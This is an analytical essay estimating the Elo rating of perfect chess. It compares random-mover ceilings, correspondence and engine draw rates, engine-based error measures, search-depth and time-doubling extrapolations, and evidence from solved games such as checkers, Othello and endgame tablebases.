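The LessWrong discussion of perfect chess began with a player who chooses uniformly among all legal moves, and whose chances can therefore be calculated without guessing about grandmasters. Suppose that each position has 35 legal moves, only one of which keeps the draw, and that a game lasts 40 moves. The random mover then draws with probability (1/35)^40, or about 1.7 × 10^−62, and its expected score is half of that.

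Putting this score into the Elo formula gives a gap of about 24,800 points. The original post has 24,520, apparently because of rounding in an intermediate step. The post then adds the random mover's rating of 477 to get a ceiling of about 25,000. With the corrected gap, the ceiling is about 25,300.

This calculation works even if chess isn't a draw. If one colour can force a win, the random mover has the winning side in half of its games and wins those with probability (1/35)^40. It loses the other half, so its expected score is the same as before.

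A stronger hypothetical player gives a lower ceiling. If each position has three sensible moves, one of which keeps the draw, and the player picks among them at random, the gap to perfect play is about 7,750 points. This player is surely weaker than Carlsen was at his peak of 2882, so perfect play can't be rated above roughly 10,600.

These results depend heavily on the length of the game. Computer games on one server in the 2000s averaged 64 moves, and *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) gives an average of almost 82 moves for a recent championship match between engines. Rounded to the nearest hundred, the ceilings are:

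| Moves per game | Ceiling from the random mover | Ceiling from the random sensible mover |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25,300 | 10,600 |
| 64 | 40,100 | 15,200 |
| 82 | 51,200 | 18,700 |

Each extra move adds 618 points to the first ceiling and 191 to the second. The second figure is exactly one skill level, because a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly divides the player's score by three. A perfect player could also prolong the game on purpose, so a ceiling based on average game length isn't a strict upper limit.

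The rating of 477 is also doubtful. It comes from a tournament of deliberately odd chess programs, and one commenter thought −300 would be more realistic among human players. But a correction of about 800 points is small relative to a ceiling of 25,000.

The assumption that only one move holds the draw matters far more. In most positions several moves do, and if two of the three sensible moves were safe on every turn, the gap over 40 moves would fall from 7,750 points to about 2,900. Conversely, the only saving move in a position may look ridiculous. A player restricted to sensible moves would then certainly lose, and the calculation would no longer give an upper limit. I would conclude from these numbers only that a ceiling probably exists. They are too high to conflict with any other estimate.

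### Draws in correspondence chess

The arguments from Kramnik, Stockfish and Friedel are all more convincing if chess is a draw, and the best evidence for this comes from correspondence chess. Players there have days for each move and may use engines as much as they like. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship, and CCLA, an American correspondence league, lists the results of the finals:

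| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The dip in the draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and 116 of the 120 games that didn't involve him were draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that he seems to have forfeited most of his games in satisfactory positions, and that another loss was probably a clerical error. It counts only one ordinary win in the event.

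Every game played to a finish in the 33rd World Correspondence Chess Championship final was a draw. A contributor to the forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games. The results also list wins, but these didn't come from play. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, counted nine and thought that a player had quit. Harvey Williamson replied in the same thread that the finalist Aleksandr Dronov had died that December. *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion* records that he had drawn six of his 16 games, which leaves ten unfinished. Those ten and the 126 draws make up all 136 games of the final.

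Draws are also common outside the finals, making up around 98% of games in many tournaments according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025). Results can no longer separate the players, so Nickel arranged a tournament to test a scoring system that gives extra credit to a player who draws with more material.

After a run of 126 draws, the chance of a decisive game could still be as high as about 2%. But if White had a forced win from the starting position, players with this much time and computing power would probably find at least part of it, and White's results would probably improve as engines got better. Instead, White's share of wins fell from 44% in the first final to 4% in the thirtieth.

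### Why engine championships use unbalanced openings

In the 100-game final match of the 2025 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the engines started from 50 openings that the organisers had chosen to favour one side, and each engine played both colours in every opening. From these positions, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, by 36 wins to 21 with only 43 draws, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025).

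The organisers use unbalanced openings because balanced ones produce too many draws. Jeroen Noomen, who prepares the openings, explained on the news site Chessdom that in earlier matches a draw was almost certain whenever the engine Leela rated the starting advantage below +0.30, where +1 is roughly the value of a pawn. For the 2025 match, his team had Stockfish and Leela analyse each candidate opening for seven to ten minutes, and Chessdom reports that the team preferred lines where the two engines expected different continuations.

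An earlier match shows the effect of this bias well because Noomen arranged its openings from the least to the most unbalanced. Sadler, in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, reports five wins each in the first 70 games, then nine wins to three in Stockfish's favour in the last 30. The share of decisive games therefore rose from 14% to 40% with the same two engines. *Season 20 superfinal statistics* (2021) gives a draw rate of 78% for that match, compared with 47% in the 2025 match of season 27. Engines improved between the two matches, which would normally mean more draws, so the openings probably caused the fall.

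Which side won also fits this explanation. *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026) reports 91 wins in the 224 games of the 2026 qualifying division, all by White and including two caused by crashes. These engines can convert a large advantage for White, but the normal advantage of moving first doesn't seem to be enough to win.

### Could the engines share blind spots?

Engines might miss the same winning plans, so draws between them might show only that their evaluations agree. This is a concern in correspondence chess because many players consult Stockfish. Uski joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing in the 33rd final.

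Engines had blind spots in the past. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes two that he exploited before winning the 32nd championship. In one game, engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found another move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for them to calculate. In the other, from 2017, he played a move that seemed to lose a piece until the analysis went several moves deeper.

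Players who found engines' mistakes a few years earlier have kept looking for more, but they now rarely find one that wins. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game in the 32nd final, against Sergey Osipov. He took 37 moves to provoke one pawn advance and believed he could force the next, but not before Osipov could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Edwards tried something else, and the game still ended in a draw.

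If older engines often drew theoretically lost games, newer, stronger ones should be able to win from those positions. Chessdom describes each season's Stockfish as clearly stronger than the last, but *ELO rating* points out that Stockfish's developers measure progress from unbalanced openings because balanced ones no longer show it. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, one contributor doubted that a modern engine could win even 10% of correspondence games against Stockfish 10, from 2018, if the older engine had eight hours per move. Testing this would take fairly few resources. Blind spots unique to the old version would not easily explain a high draw rate, though old and new versions could still share some.

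Engines still do not play perfectly. Any opening has only one result under perfect play, so two perfect players who played it twice with colours switched would score one point each, either with two draws or with one win each. Stockfish finished the 2025 match against Leela 15 points ahead. An engine can gain at most two points on its opponent in a pair of games, so at least eight of the 50 openings must have involved a mistake or a loss on time. Leela lost one game on time in a drawn position. According to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Stockfish beat another engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in 2026, a margin that also requires mistakes.

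These mistakes occur in openings chosen to be close to the border between a draw and a win, where a small inaccuracy can change the result. From the normal starting position, engines seem to have enough margin that the same inaccuracies do no harm. The draw rates are therefore stronger evidence that chess is a draw than that engines are close to perfect, and they don't settle Regan's premise about Stockfish 17. An opponent who knew exactly where Stockfish goes wrong might be able to steer the game towards that border. To show that Stockfish isn't top-class, such an opponent would have to score more than 75% against a slightly randomised copy, which means winning more than half of the games even if it never loses.

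## Chess estimates from move errors, search depth and draw rates

The score-based ceilings depend on how often a champion or an engine would draw against a perfect player, which nobody has observed. Another approach is to measure something that changes with playing strength and extend the trend to perfect play. Stronger players make smaller errors, engines play better when they search deeper, and strong players draw with each other more often than weak players do. The resulting estimates of a perfect player's rating range from below 3200 to above 10,000.

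### Scoring moves against an engine

A chess professional may play only 50 games in a year, which is a small sample of results. But Regan points out that each game has about 30 important decisions, so 50 games contain about 1,500. An engine can score each decision.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used Rybka 3, the strongest engine on the CCRL list from 2007 to 2010, to analyze more than 6,000 games between players of nearly equal rating. In each position they studied, the engine evaluated up to 50 legal moves to a nominal depth of 13 plies. Analyzing a game took six to eight hours on one processor core. The study excluded the first eight moves, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

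The raw error of a move is the engine's evaluation of the best move minus its evaluation of the move played. Players make larger raw errors when one side is well ahead, so Regan and Haworth shrink the errors in such positions by measuring them as differences in ln(1 + x), where x is the size of the advantage in pawns. Giving up half a pawn counts as ln(1.5), or 0.41, in a level position, but as ln(3) − ln(2.5), or 0.18, for a player who is two pawns ahead.

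The next step is a model of how a player chooses among the moves. If δ is the scaled error of a move and p₀ is the probability of the engine's first choice, the probability p of that move comes from

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c) and p = p₀^(1/y),

with p₀ set so that the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. The number s is the player's sensitivity, and a smaller s means that the player distinguishes finer differences between moves. The number c is consistency, and a larger c makes bad moves rarer.

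Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and one is worse by a scaled error of 0.1, about a tenth of a pawn in a level position. For players rated 2700, Regan and Haworth's final values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513. These give 1/y ≈ 3.07, and solving p₀ + p₀^3.07 = 1 gives the better move a probability p₀ of 0.69. For players rated 2200, with s = 0.120 and c = 0.478, that probability is 0.65. With a scaled error of 0.5, the model gives the worse move a probability of 14% for the stronger player and 20% for the weaker one. A gap of 500 rating points changes the probabilities for any one decision by only a few percentage points, so the method needs thousands of moves.

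Regan and Haworth estimated s and c for a group of players by adjusting them until the model matched how often those players chose the engine's first move, its second move and so on. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2700 chose the first move 56.3% of the time and had an average scaled error of 0.056. The figures were 48.3% and 0.092 at 2200, and 42.9% and 0.137 at 1600. The decline in average error was nearly linear, at about 0.0075 per 100 rating points from 1600 to 2200 and 0.0072 from 2200 to 2700. Games from the 1970s and 1990s gave similar values for players with the same ratings.

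### From average error to a rating

In 2012 Regan turned this relationship into a rating formula. He used each group's fitted s and c to calculate the average error such players would make on the same set of positions, taken from world championship games of 2005 to 2007. This reduces the advantage of players who happened to face easy positions.

| Elo rating | Expected average error | Rating from the formula |
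|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.0572 | 2689 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 | 2609 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 | 2509 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 | 2417 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 | 2272 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 | 2210 |

The last column comes from a straight line fitted to the other two:

rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error.

For the top row, the formula gives 3571 − 15413 × 0.0572 = 2689, which is 11 points below the true rating. With an average error of zero, it gives 3571.

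The table covers 500 rating points, and the estimate extends the line another 871 points beyond the top row. The slope is fairly stable within the data. A line through only the top three rows reaches zero error at about 3670, and one through the bottom three at about 3530. If the relationship stays linear down to zero error, the estimate is probably accurate to within 100 or 200 points, but games between humans can't show whether it does.

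Average error also depends on what the opponent does. In the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, nearly all of games 10 to 29 were drawn. Regan's method gives these games a combined rating of 3002, almost 300 points above the players' actual ratings. They may have played very well, but it is also easier to avoid errors in quiet positions. A perfect player who wanted to win would make the game very challenging for the opponent. In the forum thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* (2016), Regan acknowledged that his ratings mainly measured accuracy and did not yet include a robust measure of this challenge.

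### A judge of limited strength

The engine that scores the moves is a bigger problem. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the depth they used, would play at a level of only 2650 to 2700, no stronger than the best players whose moves it scored.

If this version of Rybka scored its own tournament games, its average error would be zero, because it would always have played its own first choice. The formula would then rate it at 3571, about 900 points too high. A perfect player would sometimes play a better move than Rybka's first choice, and Rybka would count that as an error, so the formula would rate the perfect player below Rybka.

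An engine of limited strength distorts the estimate in two opposite ways. It misses some deep mistakes and scores them as zero error. As players improve, these make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes, so the measured error reaches zero while the players are still making real mistakes, and the estimate comes out too low. The engine also penalises some good moves, so even a perfect player would have a measured error above zero. Extending the line to zero therefore makes the estimate too high. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

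The same problem appears at higher ratings when a stronger engine judges the moves. Regan's 2025 seminar notes at the University at Buffalo refit the relationship between rating and error to recent games, using newer engines in a mode he rates at about 3100 to 3200. For classical games from the second half of 2024, a straight-line fit reaches zero error at 3193. For games from January 2025, a quadratic fit reaches it at about 3500. These estimates are close to or below the ratings of today's best engines, even after conversion to the FIDE scale.

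Regan also extrapolated a second measure, the share of moves that match the engine's first choice, and his line reaches 100% at a rating above 5000. Match rates and average errors also conflict in Regan and Haworth's older data. A straight line through the match rates for ratings from 2200 to 2700 reaches 100% at about 5600, but the average errors from the same games give an estimate of 3571.

Full agreement with an engine is a poor definition of perfection because perfect players can choose different moves. *CSE702 Week 3*, a handout from the same University at Buffalo seminar, lists a version of the measure that also credits moves the engine values equally. When Regan tried this in 2016, the rating for full agreement was still only a little under 5000. Strong engines agree with each other about 75% of the time at the depths he uses, so 75% is a more sensible target than 100%. On the line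 through the older match rates, 75% corresponds to a rating of about 3950. Regan's similar calculation in 2016 gave a figure above 4000.

For Titled Tuesday, a series of online blitz tournaments on Chess.com, the fitted line reaches zero error at a rating above 4600. Regan subtracts about 600 points because people play worse at blitz and at least 200 because Chess.com's ratings run higher than FIDE's, which leaves roughly 3800. Even after these corrections, the estimate is about 600 points higher than the 3200 or so that the same straight-line method gives for classical games.

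Regan thinks the limits of the engine analysis could explain all these discrepancies. He considers his data reliable up to about 3100, which is enough to distinguish Carlsen from an engine. Beyond that level the data reach "a horizon of noise" and can't distinguish a 3300 player from a perfect one. He warns that any estimate above that level needs other evidence.

### Searching deeper

Engines can play far above the human range, so a trend measured on them needs less extrapolation to reach perfect play. Ferreira (2013) had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at fixed depths of 6 to 20 plies, and used the results to calculate the rating difference between each pair of depths. He then analysed the quality of play at the 2013 Candidates Tournament, whose winner plays for the world championship, to place these differences on the human scale, and estimated Houdini's rating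 at depth 20 as 2894. Relative to the depth-20 version, each ply was worth 66.3 rating points.

The LessWrong discussion of perfect chess extends this trend to the end of the game. If most games finish within 80 plies, a search 60 plies deeper than Ferreira's should see everything, and the rating is

2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6872.

A reply there reasonably used the average length of computer games instead, which is 64 moves, or 128 plies. The same formula then gives 2894 + 108 × 66.3, or 10,054, which is more than 3,000 points higher. The original poster found this annoying because their intuition was about 6500.

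The calculation treats a search to depth 80 as if it covered every possible sequence of 80 plies. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 10^123 such sequences. Engines instead discard most moves early and search a few lines much deeper. According to the Stockfish project, examining every move would limit an engine to a depth of perhaps 8 or 10. Version 15.1 considers an average of only 1.5 moves per ply at a nominal depth of 50. At that rate, a search to depth 80 requires about 10^14 positions. A computer that examined 100 million positions a second would finish in two weeks, but it would not be expected to play perfectly.

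The same nominal depth can involve very different amounts of search in different engines. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, shows that Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position, because the newer engine skips far more moves. The value of 66.3 points per ply therefore applies only to one version of Houdini between depths 6 and 20, and Ferreira noticed diminishing returns even within that range. The deeper an engine searches, the less often another ply changes its choice of move.

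### What each doubling of time is worth

Thinking time is easier to compare across engines than depth. In 2016, fastgm's *Doubling of time control* matched the engine Komodo 9.3 against copies of itself with twice as much time, playing 3,000 games at each step. The shortest games allowed 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the longest allowed 256 times as much. The eight doublings gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points, or 766 in total. The forum contributor Kai Laskos placed the version with the most time at 3260 on the CCRL list for slower games.

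If the gains shrink quickly enough, they add up to a limit, and that limit is an estimate of perfect play. But the eight figures can be continued in several ways:

| How the gains continue after 51 points | Further gain | Limit on the CCRL scale |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 13 points smaller than the last | 73 | 3333 |
| A levelling-off curve fitted by a forum contributor | 97 | 3357 |
| Each is 14% smaller than the last | 319 | 3579 |
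| Each is 10% smaller than the last | 466 | 3726 |

The second row comes from a later page of *Doubling of time control*, where the contributor Ajedrecista fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the total gain. A decline of 13 points or 14% per doubling is the average over fastgm's eight figures. The 10% decline comes from a rule of thumb in the thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, where the gain from doubling is 100 × t^(−0.15) for a thinking time of t seconds per move. Each doubling of t multiplies the gain by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90. The gains could also shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit.

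Laskos himself thought these results pointed to a rating of 3700 to 3800, where he expected more thinking time to bring no further gain and all of Komodo's games against itself to end in draws. But in *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, from the same year, he extrapolated to 4400 to 4800, also from fastgm's Komodo tests.

Later engines have shown that the lowest limits, 3333 and 3357, are clearly too low. *Real engine ELO* (2026) reports a rating of about 3600 for Stockfish 17.1 on CCRL's slower list, though the comparison isn't exact because CCRL has changed its time limits since 2016. A curve showing how much one program gains from extra time doesn't predict how much better a new program will play in the same time. *Useful data* reports that in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much time to play as well as Stockfish 17.

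*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes a more general test of more than 110,000 games, in which the gain from each doubling of the number of positions searched also shrank, until the curve was almost flat. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move, a fraction of a second's search on a modern computer, to defeat an engine about as strong as a top human. The flat part of the curve is the least certain, since the matches with the longest searches had only a few hundred games.

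### How draws hide improvement

Part of this flattening comes from the way Elo counts draws. In an example from Stockfish, the winner of a match has 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This 58.5% score corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points. If the draws are excluded, the 9.5-to-1 ratio of wins to losses corresponds to a lead of 391 points.

Adam Hair measured the effect with the engine Gaviota, in games where one copy examined twice as many positions per move as the other. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, he reports that the gain from doubling fell from 194 Elo points when the weaker copy examined 2,000 positions per move to 124 when it examined 128,000. When he left out the draws, the gain fell only from 265 to 245. The stronger copy still won about four games for every one it lost, but more games were drawn.

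The tests in *Useful data* show the same thing with modern engines. Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14, first with equal time and then with four times as much for Stockfish 14. The difference between the two results shows how much the extra time helps the older engine. The project also uses a measure based on game pairs, which ignores tied pairs and compares how many pairs each engine wins. This measure isn't in Elo points, so its values can only be compared with others in the same column.

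| Time per game | Openings | Elo gain from four times the time | Gain in the pair-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | Balanced | 98 | 132 |
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | Unbalanced | 124 | 145 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | Balanced | 52 | 105 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | Unbalanced | 76 | 123 |

With balanced openings, the Elo gain from quadrupling the time almost halves between the faster and slower games. The pair-based gain falls by only a fifth. Every column shows diminishing returns, but Elo from balanced openings exaggerates how quickly the gains shrink.

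A ceiling on the Elo scale can still be correct, but it applies to engines that play similar opponents from the normal starting position. It is much weaker evidence of how a player who looks for weaknesses would score against those engines, or of how large a human champion's disadvantage would be.

### Extending the draw rate

If chess is a draw, two perfect players always draw with each other. One can therefore estimate the rating of perfect play by plotting how often equally rated players draw and finding where the draw rate reaches 100%. In *God's Chess Rating*, Rutman (2021) plotted humans and engines on one graph, and his straight line reached 100% at a rating of 5237. He called this a rough attempt at a lower bound and added that the curve should flatten as it approaches 100%, so the true figure could be much higher.

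Other estimates, based on draw rates, are about 1,500 points lower. A reader who commented on Friedel's article about the 4000 ceiling had extrapolated the draw percentages of computer games around 2010, as ratings rose and games got longer. He estimated 3800, and in 2026 he thought 3700 might be closer.

Estimates like these can differ so much because they depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose players rated 2700 draw half their games with each other and players rated 3100 draw 60%. A straight line adds 10 percentage points every 400 rating points. An equally simple logistic curve multiplies the ratio of draws to decisive games by 1.5 over the same interval. Both fit the two observations exactly.

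| Draw rate | Rating on the straight line | Rating on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2700 | 2700 |
| 60% | 3100 | 3100 |
| 90% | 4300 | 4870 |
| 99% | 4660 | 7230 |
| 100% | 4700 | Never reached |

The straight line reaches a 100% draw rate at 4700, but the logistic curve never does, so anyone who uses the curve must decide which draw rate is close enough to perfect play. Raising that threshold from 90% to 99% adds more than 2,300 points to the estimate. More data between 2700 and 3100 would barely help to choose between the line and the curve, since they almost coincide there.

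Data from the strongest engines suggest that the draw rate rises much more steeply with rating. According to the Stockfish project, top engines already draw nearly 100% of their games against each other from balanced openings. These engines are rated around 3600 on CCRL's slower list, so a curve that passes through their results reaches 100% not far above that rating, which supports the forum estimates of 3700 to 3800.

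But draw rates depend heavily on the openings, as the engine championships show. In one test in *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time as Stockfish 17, and 92% of game pairs finished level from balanced openings but only 49% from unbalanced ones. A plot that mixes human tournaments with engine matches also mixes different openings and time limits, so its slope partly reflects those differences.

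A high draw rate between equals also doesn't show that they are close to perfect play. A contributor to *the rating of a perfect player* noted that players rated around 2700 often draw with each other, yet top engines score close to 100% against them. Someone extrapolating in 1990 from human grandmasters alone could have taken these draws as a sign of approaching perfection, and draws between engines could be misleading us in the same way now.

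By 2020 Laskos had given up on a general answer. On the later page of *Doubling of time control*, he explained that results depend on the openings, the opponents, how the rating model treats draws, and which perfect player is meant.

### The estimates in skill levels

All three methods assume that a trend continues through a range where nobody has data, and researchers often choose the curve by judging which answer looks sensible. In charts for a University at Buffalo seminar, Regan uses a cubic curve for one of his measures partly because it gives a "more-plausible extrapolation". This is a reasonable way to choose a curve, but its endpoint then can't count as independent evidence. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, objected in *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* that a program able to search the whole game might be much stronger or weaker than the trend suggests. Researchers can check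 such extrapolations only in games where perfect play is known.

The estimates can at least be compared by what they imply for a champion rated 2850, between Carlsen's current rating and his peak. If perfect play is rated 6872, it is 4,022 points above the champion, who would draw about one game in 5.7 billion against it. If chess is a draw with perfect play, games last 60 moves, and each of the champion's moves carries the same risk of turning a draw into a loss, then the champion has a one in 5.7 billion chance of making 60 safe moves in a row. This means that each move is safe with probability 0.69. The champion would make a losing mistake on 31% of moves and would typically be lost by the third or fourth move.

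That is not believable, because champions know sound opening moves well beyond that point. The estimate of 10,054 is even less believable, because it implies a losing mistake on every second move. An estimate of 3600 implies that the champion makes a losing mistake about once in 17 moves, and 4000 implies about once in 11. Both rates are plausible against an opponent who makes every decision difficult. The risk surely varies from move to move in real games, so these rates are only a rough check, but they count strongly against the estimates from search depth.

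The table below does not convert ratings between scales. The estimates from engine data use CCRL's scale, and the rule of thumb for converting them to FIDE ratings would reduce 3700–3800 to about 3430–3500, which is three to three and a half skill levels above the champion.

| Estimate of perfect play | Rating | Skill levels above 2850 | Champion's losing mistakes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero error, straight line, 2024 games | 3193 | 1.8 | 2% |
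| Zero error, quadratic curve, January 2025 games | 3500 | 3.4 | 5% |
| Zero error, 2012 formula, rounded up | 3600 | 3.9 | 6% |
| Forum estimates from draw rates and doublings | 3700–3800 | 4.5–5.0 | 7–8% |
| Friedel's ceiling | 4000 | 6.0 | 9% |
| Higher extrapolation of the Komodo doublings | 4400–4800 | 8.1–10.2 | 13–16% |
| Full agreement with the engine | Above 5000 | Over 11 | Over 17% |
| Straight line through draw rates | 5237 | 12.5 | 20% |
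| Search to 80 plies | 6872 | 21.1 | 31% |
| Search to 128 plies | 10,054 | 37.7 | 49% |

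## Games in which perfect play is known

Computers have solved several games smaller than chess and Go, so players of those games can be compared with perfect play. A weak solution gives the value of the starting position and a strategy for each side that secures at least that value. A strong solution gives the value of every position.

### Checkers

Marion Tinsley may have come closer to perfect play in checkers than anyone has in chess or Go. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, reports that after a loss in 1950, Tinsley finished alone in first place in every tournament he played except his last, in 1994. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) counts seven lost games since 1948, and ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* gives the same number for 1950 to 1995. If these counts cover all the thousands of games Schaeffer mentions, Tinsley lost fewer than one game in 250.

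Two of the losses came in London in August 1992, against Chinook, a program Schaeffer's team built. According to the University of Alberta, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. He withdrew from a rematch in 1994 and died the next year.

*Checkers is solved* (2007) announced that the game is a draw, after dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. Organisers of top-level matches choose the opening moves by lot. If the openings in Tinsley's London match against Chinook were also theoretical draws, every decisive game contained a losing mistake, which means Tinsley made one in at least two games and Chinook in at least four. Some of the drawn games may contain mistakes by both sides that cancelled out.

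If a perfect player had won the two games that Chinook won against Tinsley and drawn the other 37, Tinsley would have scored 47.4%, which puts him 18 rating points behind, or about a tenth of a skill level. Because 39 games is a small sample, his true loss rate could have been as high as 17%, which would make the gap about 60 points. A perfect player who had studied Tinsley might have beaten him more often than Chinook did, but even if Tinsley had lost half the games and drawn the rest, he would have been only one skill level behind.

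In 1992, adding a rating gap to a strong player's rating would have been a good way to estimate the rating of perfect play in checkers. If Tinsley could draw at least half his games against any opponent, perfect play was at most 191 points above his rating, and that was probably right. The same assumption would have been harder to justify for the next-best players, since Tinsley usually won his title matches by wide margins.

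Error rates measured in games between humans can make a champion's play look much more accurate than it would against a more demanding opponent. In the match, Tinsley lost about one game in 20 to Chinook, at least ten times his loss rate against people.

Expert analysis of checkers was less reliable than Tinsley's results might suggest. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted that assessment in less than a second.

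### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and turning over any opposing discs they enclose. The player with more discs at the end wins. Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that the game is a draw if both players play perfectly, as human experts had predicted.

Takizawa began with the 2,958,551 essentially different positions that have 50 empty squares, ten moves into the game. The engine Edax evaluated each one for ten seconds, or longer if it looked close to a draw. He then selected 2,587 of these positions whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw. He checked these predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and found all 2,587 correct.

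This is good evidence that a strong engine can judge an Othello opening, but it doesn't show that the engine played perfectly. The 2,587 positions weren't a random sample, and the proof depended mostly on whether each position was a win, loss or draw, rather than on the exact score. Takizawa suspects that Edax makes large systematic errors when it evaluates positions that rarely occur in real games.

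How far human champions are from perfect Othello is much less certain. The program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997. Ignoring draws, a program only 75 rating points stronger would win six games in a row one time in twenty, so the match shows that Murakami could have played better but gives little indication of how much. Takizawa's program would be a poor opponent for measuring the gap, because it guarantees at least a draw but doesn't always exploit a blunder. A better test would be to solve positions from the later stages of championship games and count how often a player's move changed the result under perfect play.

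### Mistakes in chess endgames

Chess tablebases are strong solutions for positions with few pieces. Many also store a distance for each position, such as the number of moves to checkmate if the winning side mates as quickly as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports a seven-piece position that requires 1,034 plies before a winning capture. Lichess, a free chess site, describes a partial eight-piece tablebase that covers about half of the eight-piece endings people reach in practice.

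In *Data-mining chess databases* (2010), Bleicher, Haworth and van der Heijden checked 4.5 million games by players of many levels. Of these, 266,236 reached a position with six or fewer pieces, including kings.

| What happened after six pieces remained | Share of games |
|---|---|
| No mistakes by either side | 87.5% |
| Mistakes by both sides that cancelled out | 3.3% |
| A net change of half a point | 8.4% |
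| A net change of a full point | 0.15% |

The remaining games reached this stage with one side down to a lone king. The error rate is low partly because many games were already decided, or clearly drawn, when the tables began to apply. The players still missed 1,914 checkmates in one move.

Some other missed wins were beyond any human. In a 2007 game between the grandmasters Karjakin and Shirov, Shirov had a theoretical win with a rook and bishop against two knights, but forcing checkmate would have taken 209 moves, and the game ended in a draw. The tables ignored the fifty-move rule, which would very probably have made the position a draw anyway.

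Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied individual moves instead of whole games. They used six-piece tables to check for mistakes in about 880,000 positions from tournament games by strong players and 24.6 million positions from online amateur games. They left out lost positions, because a player who is already losing can't make the result worse.

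The share of legal moves that are mistakes turned out to be a good measure of difficulty. Call this share β, and suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular mistake. The chance of a mistake is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these mistake rates:

| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs | Tournament players |
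|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The difficulty of a position often mattered more than the player's skill. Players rated 2700 made more mistakes when 90% of the legal moves were wrong than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were wrong. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones.

These results matter for estimates of the rating of perfect chess that extend a straight line to zero error. Anderson and colleagues found that the mistake rate falls smoothly as ratings rise but flattens at higher ratings, so a line drawn through the steeper part would reach zero at too low a rating. If the errors in Regan's data flatten in the same way above 2700, his estimate of 3571 is too low. But Regan measures errors in fractions of a pawn over the whole game, so they might not follow the same curve.

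Even the best players have room to improve in endgames. New In Chess' *Revealing mistakes by a strong grandmaster* (2025) discusses the difficulties of Michael Adams, a former world number four, against a much lower-rated opponent. According to the article, he struggled because a lifetime is too short to learn everything needed to play endgames perfectly.

### Engines against the tables

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial positions from a set of three- and four-piece endings. They compared an early neural network, with a self-play rating of 1717, with a later one rated 3062. Each network chose moves first without search and then with a small search of 400 simulations. Across the six four-piece endings, with 20.6 million positions, the mistake rates were:

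| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early, rated 1717 | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Later, rated 3062 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The later network with search made 714 mistakes, about one in every 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endings. In one position, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

For the figures without search, the rating at which mistakes reach zero depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through 10.0% and 0.23% reaches zero at a rating of 3094, 32 points above the later network. If each rating point removes the same proportion of the remaining mistakes, the curve never reaches zero. Two networks are too few to show which curve is right, but the second looks more like the flattening that Anderson and colleagues found in humans.

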